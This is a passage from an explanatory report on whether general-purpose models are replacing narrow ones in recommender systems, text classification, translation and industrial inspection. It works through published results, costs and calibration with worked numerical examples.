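2. Pre-ranking scores these candidates with a small model and keeps the best.
3. Ranking uses a larger model to predict how the user would respond to each remaining item.
4. Reranking arranges the top items into a list and applies rules, for example on variety or the spacing of ads.

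*Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova et al., 2026) describes a recommendation cascade at the streaming service Yandex Music. More than 15 generators produce about 10,000 candidates, a pre-ranker cuts them to 3,000, and a separate ranker puts those in order. *TGR* (2026), by a team at the Chinese company Tencent, mentions catalogues of tens to hundreds of millions of items and a limit of tens of milliseconds per stage. A single stage can itself be a large system. For example, Meta (2024) built Andromeda, an engine for ad retrieval alone, around a particular Nvidia chip.

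The main weakness of a cascade is that an item dropped early can't come back. If retrieval and pre-ranking each keep 80% of the items a user would like best, only 64% of those items reach the final ranker, however good it is. Engineers also train each stage separately, so improving one stage may not improve the final list.

### The click-prediction model

The ranking stage usually relies on a click-prediction model. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Kunlun*, define its job as estimating

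P(click | u, i, S)

where u is the user, i is the item and S is the sequence of items the user has interacted with. The model looks up embeddings in large tables, which have a row for each user, item, advertiser and so on. It summarizes the user's history, often giving more weight to past items that resemble the candidate. A neural network then combines all these numbers into a probability.

Most of the parameters are in these tables, as in Meta's GEM. A table that stores 64 numbers for each of 100 million items has 6.4 billion parameters, while the network that combines the rows might have 10 million.

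Many systems also predict likes, purchases or viewing time, and rank items by a weighted sum of the predictions. For ads, the platform multiplies the predicted click rate by the advertiser's bid, so the predicted probabilities have to be accurate, not just in the right order. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 per click for an ad with a 1% chance of being clicked, and another bids $6 for an ad with a 0.3% chance. The first ad is worth $20 per 1,000 views and the second $18. If the model overestimates the second ad's chance at 0.4%, that ad appears to be worth $24 and wins the auction.

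For this reason, Hou and colleagues measure error by normalized entropy, which is the model's log loss divided by the log loss from always predicting the average click rate. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

### Items as short codes

A generative recommender directly generates the items to recommend, much as a language model generates words. It can't have a separate token for each of a billion videos, so it represents each video as a short sequence of tokens called a semantic ID.

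The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) explains how Kuaishou builds these codes. An existing model for images and text processes each video's caption, speech, cover and five of its frames. Further training moves the embeddings of videos that appeal to the same users closer together. An algorithm sorts the embeddings into clusters and records the number of the cluster nearest to each video as a token. It subtracts that cluster's center from the video's embedding, sorts the remainders into new clusters, and repeats this until each video has three tokens.

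Real embeddings have many dimensions, but the method also works with a single number, such as 37.4. If the first set of centers is 10, 40 and 70, the nearest is the second, which leaves a remainder of −2.6. The second set is −3, 0 and 3, and the center nearest to that remainder is the first, which leaves 0.4. The third set is −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the nearest center is the third. The semantic ID is therefore (2, 1, 3), which stands for 40 − 3 + 0.5 = 37.5. With 1,000 clusters at each of three levels, 3,000 tokens can form a billion codes. Similar items tend to share their first tokens, so what the model learns about one video also helps with others, including new ones.

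The recommender reads the user's history as a sequence and predicts the code of the next item one token at a time. Yi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation*, write the probability of an item with code (z₁, …, z_L), given the history x, as

p(z₁, …, z_L | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · … · p(z_L | x, z₁, …, z_L₋₁)

Beam search finds many likely codes by keeping a fixed number of the most likely partial codes at each step. Suppose it keeps two, and the most likely first tokens are token 2 (with a probability of 0.5), token 7 (0.3) and token 4 (0.2). The search drops token 4. If the best continuation has a probability of 0.4 after token 2 and 0.9 after token 7, the combined probabilities are 0.20 and 0.27. The best code therefore starts with token 7, and a search that always took the most likely token would have missed it.

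Later tokens cannot recover the items whose codes start with 4, so generation has a weakness similar to the cascade's. *TGR* reports that, in a test on Amazon beauty products, an earlier generative recommender got the third token right 77% of the time when the first two were correct and 0.6% of the time when they were not.

### How much of the cascade is gone

Generative recommenders have replaced anything from part of one stage to nearly the whole cascade. *OneRanker* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate case in Tencent's advertising system.

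| System and service | What it took over | Traffic | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARGE, a Tencent media platform | One retrieval channel | All, after a test on 6% | Click rate +0.60%, reading time +1.70% |
| OneRanker, ads on Tencent's Weixin Channels | Retrieval and pre-ranking | All | Sales from the main type of ad +0.35% to +1.34% |
| OneRec, Kuaishou's video apps | Retrieval and ranking | About 25% of requests in June 2025 | Time in app +0.54% and +1.24% |
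| Gryphon-v2, Yandex Music | Retrieval, pre-ranking and ranking | A test on 8% of users | Active users +1.41% |

BARGE generates 50 codes per request and retrieves up to ten items close to each. After the system removes duplicates, about 480 candidates remain and compete with those from other channels in the usual cascade. About 1% of them, or roughly five per request, reach the user. Users clicked on 9.93% of the BARGE items they saw, compared with 8.70% for the next best channel in the comparison. According to *TGR*, the gains grew after the full launch, possibly because the later stages had by then learned from users' responses to the new kinds of item. If so, a short test of one stage can underestimate its value.

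OneRanker searches the full catalogue of ads and passes 500 candidates to an unchanged final ranker. Its measured effect on the main sales figure shrank from 1.34% with 5% of traffic to 0.64% with 20% and 0.35% with 80%. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to traffic coverage, but it may be chance, because a constant effect of 0.5% would lie within all three confidence intervals. After the full launch, they compared OneRanker with a 5% group that still used the old system and found a gain of 2%. This gain is hard to reconcile with the larger tests, and they give no confidence interval for it. Total sales rose significantly only in the 20% phase.

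In 2025, Kuaishou's OneRec handled about a quarter of requests at 10.6% of the old pipeline's operating cost. The old pipeline used more than half of its serving resources for communication and storage. Its ranking models used only 11.2% of the chips' arithmetic capacity when answering requests, compared with 28.8% for OneRec. According to the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), Kuaishou has widely deployed the OneRec family in short video, live streaming, advertising and e-commerce. That suggests OneRec's use has grown, but it doesn't show what share of requests it now handles.

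Alibaba's wholesale site, 1688, also uses a generative recommender. Yi and colleagues found that one way of training such models made them favor popular items too much. They corrected this with two teacher models, one for popular items and one for the rest. In a 15-day online A/B test, the new model raised transaction value by 3.4% over the generative recommender already in use.

### One model at Yandex Music

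Gryphon-v2 is the clearest case of a single model replacing a cascade. It processes the user's latest 2,048 events once, generates 1,024 codes by beam search and retrieves up to 1,200 matching tracks. A small ranking module then scores each track using the same processed history. The system still generates candidates before ranking them, but both steps happen inside one network trained as a whole.

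The ranking module learns to reproduce the scores that a much larger teacher model gives to the tracks Gryphon-v2 generates. The teacher reads up to 8,000 events and would be too expensive to serve. Yandex serves one model instead of more than 15 generators and two rankers, but it still has to maintain the teacher for training.

In the A/B test, total listening time rose by 1.62% and likes by 7.12%, while the share of unfinished tracks fell by 9.65%. Response time was similar to the cascade's. This is strong evidence that one model can do the cascade's work, because the test compared it with a mature system and assigned users to separate groups.

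However, the old ranker had done better in an offline test, correctly ordering 61.4% of pairs of tracks, weighted by how differently users had responded to them, compared with 58.9% for Gryphon-v2. The old ranker had trained on a full year of data and Gryphon-v2 on only two weeks, and the pairs came from tracks that the old cascade had chosen. Even so, the live gain may come more from better candidates or fresher data than from better ranking. Yandex starts an update of the live model every ten minutes, and the live test did not separate the effects of these changes. It also covered only one personalized music feed, and Lipkina and colleagues did not measure artist diversity or long-term effects.

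### Meta's GEM

Meta has merged models mainly in training. It used to have separate prediction systems for each advertising objective on Facebook, Instagram, Reels and its other ad placements. The October 2026 version of GEM, its ads foundation model, learns from all of them. Meta credits GEM with raising conversions by 18.9% and click rates by 12%.

The announcement gives no baseline for those figures, which may combine the effects of many launches. About 17 successive gains of 1% would compound to 18.9%. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a cumulative 6% rise in conversions on Instagram and 3% on Facebook from GEM's system for modeling user histories, together with other improvements. These gains probably overlap with the 18.9%, so they can't be added to it.

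GEM uses an architecture called Kunlun. A transformer processes the user's history, and every layer also takes in facts about the user and the ad. The model also encodes the time between events, because a click yesterday can mean something different from a click last month.

Earlier designs gained little from extra computation, partly because they left most of the hardware idle. According to Hou and colleagues, such models use 3% to 15% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, compared with 40% to 60% for language models, because much of their work consists of small, irregular operations. Kunlun reorganizes these operations and raised the figure from 17% to 37% on recent Nvidia chips. Hou and colleagues describe the relation between normalized entropy, NE, and computation, C, as

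NE(C) = NE₀ − η · log(C ÷ C₀)

where NE₀ is the error at a baseline amount of computation C₀. Each doubling of computation reduces the error by the same amount, and η determines how large that reduction is. Kunlun's η was about twice that of the best earlier design. A formula like this helps Meta to predict how much a larger model will improve before paying to train it. Meta reports that GEM's total training computation quadrupled in a year.

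GEM is too slow and expensive to run on live requests, so Meta transfers what it learns to smaller models. The older method, knowledge distillation, trains a small model to match both the actual outcome for each ad and GEM's predicted probability, so only one number per example passes from GEM to the small model. Engineers measure success by the transfer ratio, the small model's improvement divided by GEM's. If an upgrade cuts GEM's error by 1% and the small model's by 0.2%, the ratio is 20%. *LoopFM* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this ratio kept falling as Meta's foundation models grew.

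LoopFM passes on more information by turning the large model's internal state into an input for the small one:

1. When GEM processes a past ad view offline, the system saves the outputs of several of its layers, which can amount to 100,000 to a million numbers.
2. A smaller network compresses them into a short embedding, and the system rounds each number to 4 bits.
3. The system stores each user's embeddings in order of time, for example the latest 200 from the past 30 days.
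4. When the user next opens the app, the small model reads this sequence along with its usual inputs.

The sequence covers only past events, so GEM never has to run while the user waits. Compression makes the storage manageable. Storing 100,000 16-bit numbers for each of 200 events would take 40 megabytes per user, or 144 petabytes for the 3.6 billion people who use Meta's apps each day. Storing 64 numbers of 4 bits per event reduces the total to about 23 terabytes.

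LoopFM roughly doubled the transfer ratio. Its first launch raised conversions by 0.5%, and two later ones raised them by 1.03% and 1.22%. It is less clear how much of this depends on a very large model. In a public test on Taobao ads, a small model's AUC rose from 0.584 to 0.619 when it was given raw records of the user's past ads, and to 0.623 when it was given LoopFM embeddings instead. The raw history alone provided nearly 90% of the gain. However, that test used models with about 6 million parameters, and GEM, which has trillions, may transfer more useful information.

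The small models also depend on GEM's embeddings staying consistent. In the same public test, using a newly trained foundation model for each day's data slightly reduced accuracy, probably because embeddings from different versions were not comparable.

### Where language models have entered

These systems borrow methods from language models but don't use a language model to do the ranking, so they are less like chatbots than the word "generative" implies. OneRec and Gryphon-v2 use transformers and next-token prediction, but their output tokens stand for videos or tracks, and they can't write a sentence. GEM has "Generative" in its full name, but it predicts clicks.

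General-purpose models help prepare some of the inputs. Yandex, for example, uses Qwen2.5-Omni, a model for text, images and sound, to extract features from tracks before it builds their codes. A narrow model still makes the recommendation.

Kuaishou's OneReason comes closest to using a language model as the recommender. Its larger version, with 8 billion parameters, can handle both ordinary text and item codes, so it can reason in words about what a user's history suggests before it generates a recommendation. The *OneReason Technical Report* compares this version with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, and finds that OneReason keeps its general abilities.

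In Kuaishou's earlier models, recommendations with written reasoning were no better than those without it. OneReason was trained to connect item codes with their meaning and to reason in separate domains, and the results were then combined. With this training, reasoning improved its scores on several benchmarks drawn from Kuaishou's services. Training on examples of reasoning also improved some recommendations that the model made without reasoning, so a company might get part of the benefit without the delay that reasoning adds.

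Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, gives a language model a more limited role. *MetaStrategy* (Lai, Lin et al., 2026) describes a model with 0.8 billion parameters that writes settings for the reranking stage. These include how much weight to give clicks or purchases, which categories to favor and what to put at the top. Ordinary software checks the settings and passes them to an existing ranking program. A separate model then chooses the best list from those produced by this program and about ten others. The language model writes new settings only when the user's situation changes, and users never wait for it.

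Lists built with these settings won 27.9% of the time, about three times the rate expected by chance among 11 equal competitors. In a seven-day A/B test, clicks rose by 2.11% and transaction value by 2.83%. The language model took over a task previously handled mostly by general formulas and rules, which are hard to tune for each user. The narrow models still predict clicks and purchases.

Tencent also runs slow reasoning before live requests arrive and stores the results as item codes, which the live recommender reads. *TGR* reports a 13.1% rise in the rate at which new users acted on the items they saw, and a 1.75% rise in a broader measure of consumption. General knowledge seems to help most when the company has little history for a user, much as language models did best on tables with few labeled rows.

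### Consolidation and replacement

These systems are mostly examples of consolidation. Gryphon-v2 and OneRec do the work of several models, but they still only recommend items. Gryphon-v2 serves a single feed, so it is arguably a large task-specific model rather than a domain foundation model. GEM consolidates training, but in serving it supplies the many smaller models that Meta still uses to answer requests. BARGE barely reduces the number of models.

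No live result here shows a general-purpose model replacing the main ranker. MetaStrategy's small model started as a language model, but Taobao trained it to write only one kind of output, which makes it task-specific. OneReason is harder to classify, because its 8-billion-parameter version would count as a replacement if it served feeds directly while keeping its general abilities.

The evidence comes from the companies themselves, which are more likely to publish successful tests than failures. Their choices are still informative, because Alibaba, Tencent and Yandex, like Meta, develop general-purpose language models yet built new narrow models for ranking. As with payments, this supports the vindication reading, but not the idea that many small models will survive.

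Semantic IDs could make it easier to replace specialized models with language models. A language model that has learned a catalogue's codes can generate 1,000 candidates without reading 1,000 descriptions, which avoids much of the computation per candidate that makes language models impractical for large feeds. It would still have to learn each company's codes and adapt to changes in users' behavior. Companies may also see little reason to pay for general abilities that a feed doesn't need. Taobao trained language models with 4 billion parameters for its ranking strategies, then used them to train the smaller one it deployed.

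## Text classification and document processing

If general-purpose models are displacing narrow ones anywhere, they should be doing so in text classification and document processing. People write invoices and complaints in ordinary language about things that appear often in a language model's training data, whereas payments and feeds depend on private records of behavior that no language model has been trained on.

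### An invoice, before and after

Suppose the hypothetical retailer receives 2,000 supplier invoices a day. An older system processes each one in steps:

1. Text recognition turns the scanned page into characters.
2. Layout analysis finds the header, the address and the table of items.
3. Entity extraction picks out the supplier, the invoice number, the date and the total.
4. Classification assigns the invoice to a budget.
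5. Rules check that the items add up to the total and send doubtful invoices to a clerk.

Each of the first four steps has its own model and usually its own set of labeled examples. Mistakes accumulate, so if each model handles 98% of invoices correctly and no later step repairs an error, about 92% come through all four steps without an error. Support tickets need fewer steps because customers have already typed the text, but they also pass through separate models whose mistakes accumulate.

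A general-purpose model that can read images does the first four steps in one call. The prompt lists the fields and budgets, and the model returns its answers in a fixed format. At 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per invoice, GPT-6 Luna would process all the retailer's invoices for about $330 a year.

The larger saving is in labor. The retailer can start with few or no labeled examples and maintains one prompt instead of four models. If the accountants also want the purchase order number, someone adds a line to the prompt. In the older system, that change might require labeling several hundred invoices and retraining the extraction model.

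A trained classifier gives a probability for each budget, so the retailer can send an invoice to a clerk when the highest probability falls below some threshold. The retailer loses this option with a language model that returns only an answer. A trained model also stays the same until its owner changes it, while a provider can update or withdraw a hosted model, and response times depend on the provider's traffic. The rules in step 5 are worth keeping with either model, since checking a sum takes little computation and catches some of the model's errors.

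A specialized model can also combine the early steps of document processing. MinerU2.5, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in September 2025, is a 1.2-billion-parameter model that only parses documents. It finds the blocks of text, tables and formulas on a shrunken image of the page, then reads each block at full resolution. A retailer could still pass the resulting text to a language model for extraction.

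### Trained encoders and prompted models

The usual narrow model for classifying text is an encoder such as BERT, a transformer that processes a whole passage at once and turns it into an embedding. A small final layer converts the embedding into a probability for each category. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only a prompt, with or without a few examples. The comparison uses macro-F1, the average across categories of the F1 score, which is 2PR ÷ (P + R) for precision P and recall R.

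| Data set | Training examples | Best encoder | Best prompted model | Encoder cost per million texts | Prompting cost per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, opinion of a film review | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| SST-2, opinion of a phrase | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| AG News, topic of an article | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| DBPedia, type of thing described | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

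The encoders matched or beat the language models on three of the four data sets. Valdes Gonzalez calls the language models' advantage on film reviews marginal, but Claude misclassified about a third fewer reviews than the best encoder, and some companies would pay for that improvement.

Median response times were 98 to 622 milliseconds for the encoders, which ran on two CPU cores, and 326 to 1,435 milliseconds for the language models. On the long film reviews, GPT-4o was faster than two of the three encoders. The language models' slowest responses took longer than the encoders' slowest responses. With examples in the prompt, the slowest 1% of Claude's answers on news articles took more than 5.7 seconds.

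The cost gap of one to two orders of magnitude has narrowed as language model prices have fallen. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens, and GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10. If Luna processed as many input tokens as GPT-4o did when prompted without examples, and produced a one-token answer, classifying a million texts would cost about $34 for IMDB, $8 for SST-2, $11 for AG News and $19 for DBPedia. These costs are close to the encoders', but Luna might be less accurate, and a company with heavy traffic could run encoders more cheaply in batches.

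The encoders in the comparison also had at least 25,000 labeled examples. Few companies have that many for a new task, so comparing the two approaches with a few hundred labels or none would be more useful.

### Models that return only decisions

A new type of model complicates that question because it returns probabilities without needing training examples. TypeSafe, a startup, released the first, called Jev, in September 2026. TypeSafe's founder describes Jev as a "System One model", after the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking (Almeida, 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*).

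A program sends the model Jev a text and one or more questions, and Jev answers all the questions at once. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) describes the three permitted types of question: choosing among options, scoring on an ordered scale, and estimating the probability that a statement is true. Jev cannot write sentences. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) compares it with Gemini 3.8 Flash on a ticket from a customer whose payouts keep failing. Gemini took 1.38 seconds to write four short lines, which the company's software would then have to interpret. Jev took 0.45 seconds and gave a probability of 0.97 that the ticket belonged with the billing team and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund.

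TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens for Jev and nothing for output. Its claim to be more than 400 times cheaper than language models depends on which model a company would otherwise use. In *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, Weisser and Lukassen (2026) paid $0.019 per 1,000 decisions for Jev, $0.033 for GPT-6 Luna and $0.684 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Jev was 36 times cheaper than Sol but less than twice as cheap as Luna, partly because TypeSafe bills every answer option as input. On the political science tasks in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Jev's billed input was 1.2 to 3.3 times as many tokens as Luna's.

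Accuracy varies by task. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found that the best language model for each task was usually more accurate than Jev but cost a median of 44 times as much. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), Jev came close to leading language models on decisions that depended on text. On numerical assessments, it got at most 39% right, compared with 58% for Gemma4-31B, an open-weight language model.

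TypeSafe also advertises calibrated probabilities, meaning answers given 80% probability should be right about 80% of the time. Islam (2026) checked this in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, using messages with 77 possible topics. Jev's average confidence was 88.1%, but its accuracy was 79.5%. Answers at full confidence were right 97.5% of the time, while answers at 60% to 70% confidence were right only 44% of the time.

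In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) argues that no model of this kind can be calibrated for everyone, because the right probability depends on each company's customers. Suppose customers who are about to leave are 7/3 times as likely as other customers to write a certain vague complaint. If half of the people who contact a company are about to leave, the complaint implies a 70% chance that the writer will leave. If only one in ten is about to leave, the chance is 21%. Jev gives both companies the same number unless the request includes information about this difference.

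A few labels can correct much of this. Temperature scaling replaces each probability pᵢ with

pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

and chooses the one number T that best fits the labeled examples. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. In Islam's test, fitting T on 50 labels cut the median calibration error from 0.092 to 0.059, and 400 labels brought almost no further gain. But Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and it gave the correct topic a probability of exactly zero for 6.2% of the messages. Zero stays zero at any temperature, so those errors remain.

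Jev is also not fully repeatable. When Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) sent it the same requests twice in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, 173 of 6,324 labels changed, almost all of them at low confidence. At that rate, about 55 of the retailer's 2,000 invoices would get a different answer on a second run.

### How many labels change the answer

Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the methods in 24 published language-processing papers, most of which had trained a model for a particular task, with Jev. Jev received each paper's label definitions but no labeled examples. It matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets.

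Those 12 included all eight test sets where the published method had not been trained on the task's labels, but only four of the 38 where it had. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately chose many difficult tasks, so a company's own tasks might favor Jev more often, but the difference between the two groups is hard to explain by that choice alone. Decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft succeeded and failed on mostly the same test sets as Jev.

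Jev's failures most often came from labeling rules that the labels' names did not reveal. In one collection of hateful posts, the annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label according to its literal meaning and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. More knowledge of the world does not help much, because the rule is a habit of one group of annotators. Jev also did badly with large sets of labels, failing to match the published method on any of the five test sets with more than 300 labels.

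Šuppa and Kopčan then allowed 500 labeled examples for training, and several hundred more for choosing the best version, on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short. They measured how much of the gap between Jev's first score and the published score each method closed. For example, if Jev scored 60 and the published method 80, a new score of 74.4 would close 72% of the gap.

| Use of the 500 labels | Median share of gap closed | Cost of building it |
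|---|---|---|
| Rewriting Jev's questions and calibrating the answers | 72% | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuning an encoder | 59% | 0.37 hours on a graphics processor |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model | 97% | 1.03 hours on a graphics processor |

In the first method, a language model proposed new questions, and a small statistical model learned to combine Jev's answers to them. In the third, Šuppa and Kopčan used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. So turning a general-purpose model into a task-specific one was the most accurate way to use a few hundred labels. The 2023 critique of Drexler's report had anticipated this approach.

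With clearer labels, a few hundred examples may not be enough to train a good classifier. Weisser and Lukassen tested models on 317 pairs, each consisting of a chatbot message and a telecom brand. The models had to tell whether the customer intended to leave that brand. The best decision models reached F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95, and GPT-6.2 Sol reached 0.94. Two classifiers trained on about 250 of the pairs at a time scored only 0.62 and 0.65. These classifiers did little better than guessing when a message showed an intention to leave one brand but not another, as when a customer announces a switch between two named providers.

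Those two classifiers were very simple, and a fine-tuned encoder would probably have done better. The corpus has been public since 2018, so the larger models' training data may include it. But the language models' advantage makes sense, because leaving a provider means the same thing everywhere and Weisser and Lukassen stated the labeling rule in the prompt.

They also cite an earlier estimate that fine-tuned models need about 100 labels on average to match prompted ones, but can need thousands on yes-or-no tasks. That range fits the results above. The crossover comes early when the model learns a rule from the labels that nobody has written down, and late or never when a sentence in the prompt can state the rule. The crossover for business tables varied similarly.

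Other recent comparisons also point in different directions:

- *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) asked why one scientific paper cites another, and concluded that a small fine-tuned encoder is both more accurate and cheaper to run once labels exist.
- In *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026), an encoder with 300 million parameters got 61.9% right and prompted GPT-5.4 got 61.3%, which is effectively a tie.
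- In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), prompted Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.2 clearly outperformed every fine-tuned encoder. Gemini took 1.21 seconds per sentence, though, and the encoders took 1 to 3.5 milliseconds.

For a company that sorts complaints overnight, that difference in speed hardly matters.

### What companies have switched

General-purpose models have only partly replaced specialized ones in machine translation, even though they are strong at it. The older technology, neural machine translation, uses networks that are trained on pairs of translated sentences and can only translate. Google began using Gemini for text in Google Translate in late 2025. According to Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost*, the change started in the United States and India and covered translation between English and nearly 20 other languages.

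By mid-September 2026, Google Translate users on Android in Japan could choose between an "advanced" model based on Gemini and the old model, labelled "classic", according to 石井 (2026) in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*. The new setting had not yet appeared in Japan on the web or on iPhones.

Businesses that buy translation have a similar choice. Google Cloud's *Google translation offerings* lists the standard neural model and a language model for translation, but the basic version of the service includes only the neural model. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) made both kinds available through a single interface, so that developers can choose by cost, speed and quality. Berezhnoy, Ramírez Sánchez and colleagues (2026) call neural translation the "proven backbone for professional workflows" and cite its much greater speed. Their company sells neural translation, which gives them an interest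 in praising it, but Google and Microsoft still offer it even though they also sell language models for translation.

DeepL built a language model specialized for translation, using more than seven years of its own data, and reports that language experts preferred its translations to those of the company's "classic" model. Here a newer narrow model is displacing an older one, although the phrase "LLM-powered" could suggest that a general-purpose model is replacing it.

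Weisser and Lukassen describe a test on transcripts of customer service calls to a telecom provider. GPT-4, given no examples, reached an F1 score of 0.95 at detecting customers who intended to leave, compared with 0.91 for the fine-tuned classifier the provider had in production. The test included only 28 such customers, so one or two calls could account for the difference. Still, the test shows that a provider with its own labels and a working classifier would have lost little accuracy by switching to GPT-4.

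A company could also use a trained classifier and a language model together. In another study that Weisser and Lukassen cite, the best language models beat a trained classifier by about 8 F1 points at recognizing what customers wanted, but the classifier was about 56 times faster. A system that sent only the classifier's uncertain cases to a language model came within about 2% of the language model's accuracy and halved the delay.

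Content moderation is harder to hand over to a prompted model because each platform has its own definition of what to remove. On the collection of hateful posts, Jev scored 41.9 with the plain label definitions and 61.2 after Šuppa and Kopčan used labels to improve the questions, slightly above the published method's 60.0. A platform that replaces its trained classifier with a prompt would therefore still need labeled posts, at least to find out where its moderators' decisions differ from its written policy. When the policy changes, however, the platform can rewrite the prompt that day, without waiting for the new labels a trained classifier would need.

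### Is Jev a narrow model?

Judged by its range of tasks, Jev is a general-purpose model, although it resembles a task-specific one in producing only a few kinds of output. The same model answers questions about bank messages, medical decisions and political texts, and a user can direct it to a new subject by writing a new question. Under the European Commission's guidelines, Jev would not be presumed to be general-purpose, because it generates neither language nor images, but its range of tasks might still qualify it.

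The way other companies build such models supports this classification. Cloudflare made its decision model, Clef, by further training Qwen3.8-27B, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Luna as both a chat model and a decision model. *Companies are paying LLMs to generate text for decisions* (Witteveen, 2026) describes an open imitation of Jev that requires no training. It reads the probabilities of the permitted answers from an ordinary language model, and it agreed with that model's written answers on 18 of 21 questions. TypeSafe has disclosed little about how Jev works internally.

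Specializing a model for decisions can still reduce its general ability. In Weisser and Lukassen's test, Mammoth-1, a decision model built from Qwen3.5-27B, got 77% of the brand-dependent churn cases right, while Qwen3.5-27B got 96%. But tuning helped two smaller models on ordinary messages.

A company that retires a trained ticket classifier and sends the tickets to Jev has replaced the classifier, even though the new system looks much like the old one from outside. Such replacement favors the remnant reading for tasks with plain labels and little training data. In *Not Every AI Task Needs an LLM*, Lorica (2026) expects "decide" to become a standard request that software sends to models, alongside requests to generate text and produce embeddings. One general-purpose model could then provide many of the bounded services that Drexler describes.

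## Industrial inspection and machine perception

A general-purpose model that can read a scanned invoice can also examine a photograph of a machine part. But most of these models are too slow for production lines, and factory defects look little like pictures on the web.

### An inspection station

A hypothetical factory makes plastic connectors. A camera hangs above the conveyor belt at a fixed height, and lamps light every part from the same angle, so good parts look almost identical in the images. The inspection system has to judge five parts per second. One part in 1,000 is defective, with faults specific to this product, such as a bent pin or a sliver of excess plastic.

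A factory could train a defect detector on images in which people have drawn boxes around faults and named them. The detector works well on the faults it was trained on but may miss new ones. A line that makes a million connectors every two days or so produces 200 defective ones in about 11 hours, but a fault that affects one part in a million appears only about once every two days.

An anomaly detector avoids this problem by learning only from good parts. PatchCore, a widely used method, works roughly as follows:

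1. A pretrained network divides each image of a good part into patches and turns each patch into an embedding.
2. The system stores a representative selection of these embeddings, M.
3. For a new image x, it measures how far each patch embedding fᵢ(x) is from the nearest stored one.
4. The largest of these distances is the part's anomaly score, and the factory rejects parts that score above a threshold.

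The score is therefore

s(x) = maxᵢ min_{m ∈ M} ‖fᵢ(x) − m‖

This kind of comparison can miss a defective part if each piece of it looks normal. *Flownomaly* (2026) gives two examples from its own method, which also learns what normal patches look like. The method missed a cable with swapped wires because each wire looked normal. It also failed to detect a missing component on a circuit board, because the gap exposed a background found on good boards too.

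### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the connector factory's model has a sensitivity of 99% (it flags 99% of defective parts) and a specificity of 99% (it passes 99% of good ones). Of 100,000 connectors, 100 are defective and the model flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99, or 9%, are for defective connectors.

If p is the share of parts that are defective, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

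share of alarms that are real = p·s ÷ (p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c))

The specificity would have to rise to 99.9% for half of the alarms to be real. The factory could instead check every flagged part again. If the second check were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, 98 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain. In practice, the same speck of dust may cause a false alarm in both checks.

Alarms come about every 18 seconds on this line, so the second check can be much slower than the first, and a general-purpose model might suit it. Roboflow's *Vision Evals*, a ranking by a company that sells computer vision tools, put Gemini 4 Carbon first in November 2026, with an average score of 89.4% on five tasks that include counting and reading text. It lists a time of 8.71 seconds and a cost of $0.0061 for the model. If those are averages per image, checking every connector would cost about $2,600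 a day, and checking only the flagged ones about $29.

### Vision foundation models

A vision foundation model is a large model pretrained on images from many sources. The main types differ in what they can do before anyone collects images at the site.

| Type | Example | Output | Use without training on the site's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised feature extractor | DINOv3 | An embedding for each patch | Compares images, but needs good parts or further training to tell what is normal |
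| Promptable segmenter | SAM 3 | Outlines of objects | Outlines things that match a short phrase or an example |
| Open-vocabulary detector | GroundingDINO | Boxes around objects | Finds things with familiar names |
| Multimodal language model | Gemini 3 Pro | Text, including box coordinates | Judges a part from written instructions and reference images |

The DINO models learn without labels. A student network and a teacher network process different views of the same picture, and the student learns to match the teacher's output.

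Meta's SAM 2 relied on prompts such as clicks and boxes, while SAM 3 can respond to a request such as one for all ripe apples, according to *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025). Carion, Gustafson and colleagues explain in *SAM 3* (2025) that the model accepts only simple noun phrases, so a request that requires reasoning needs a language model to translate it into one. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, a powerful data center chip.

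Multimodal language models are the most flexible, but they don't normally give a confidence score for each bounding box. *DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) found that asking the models for scores improved accuracy, although the scores were sometimes poorly calibrated.

Only the multimodal language model is general-purpose. The other three are domain foundation models for images, much as TabPFN is one for tables.

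### From no examples to full training

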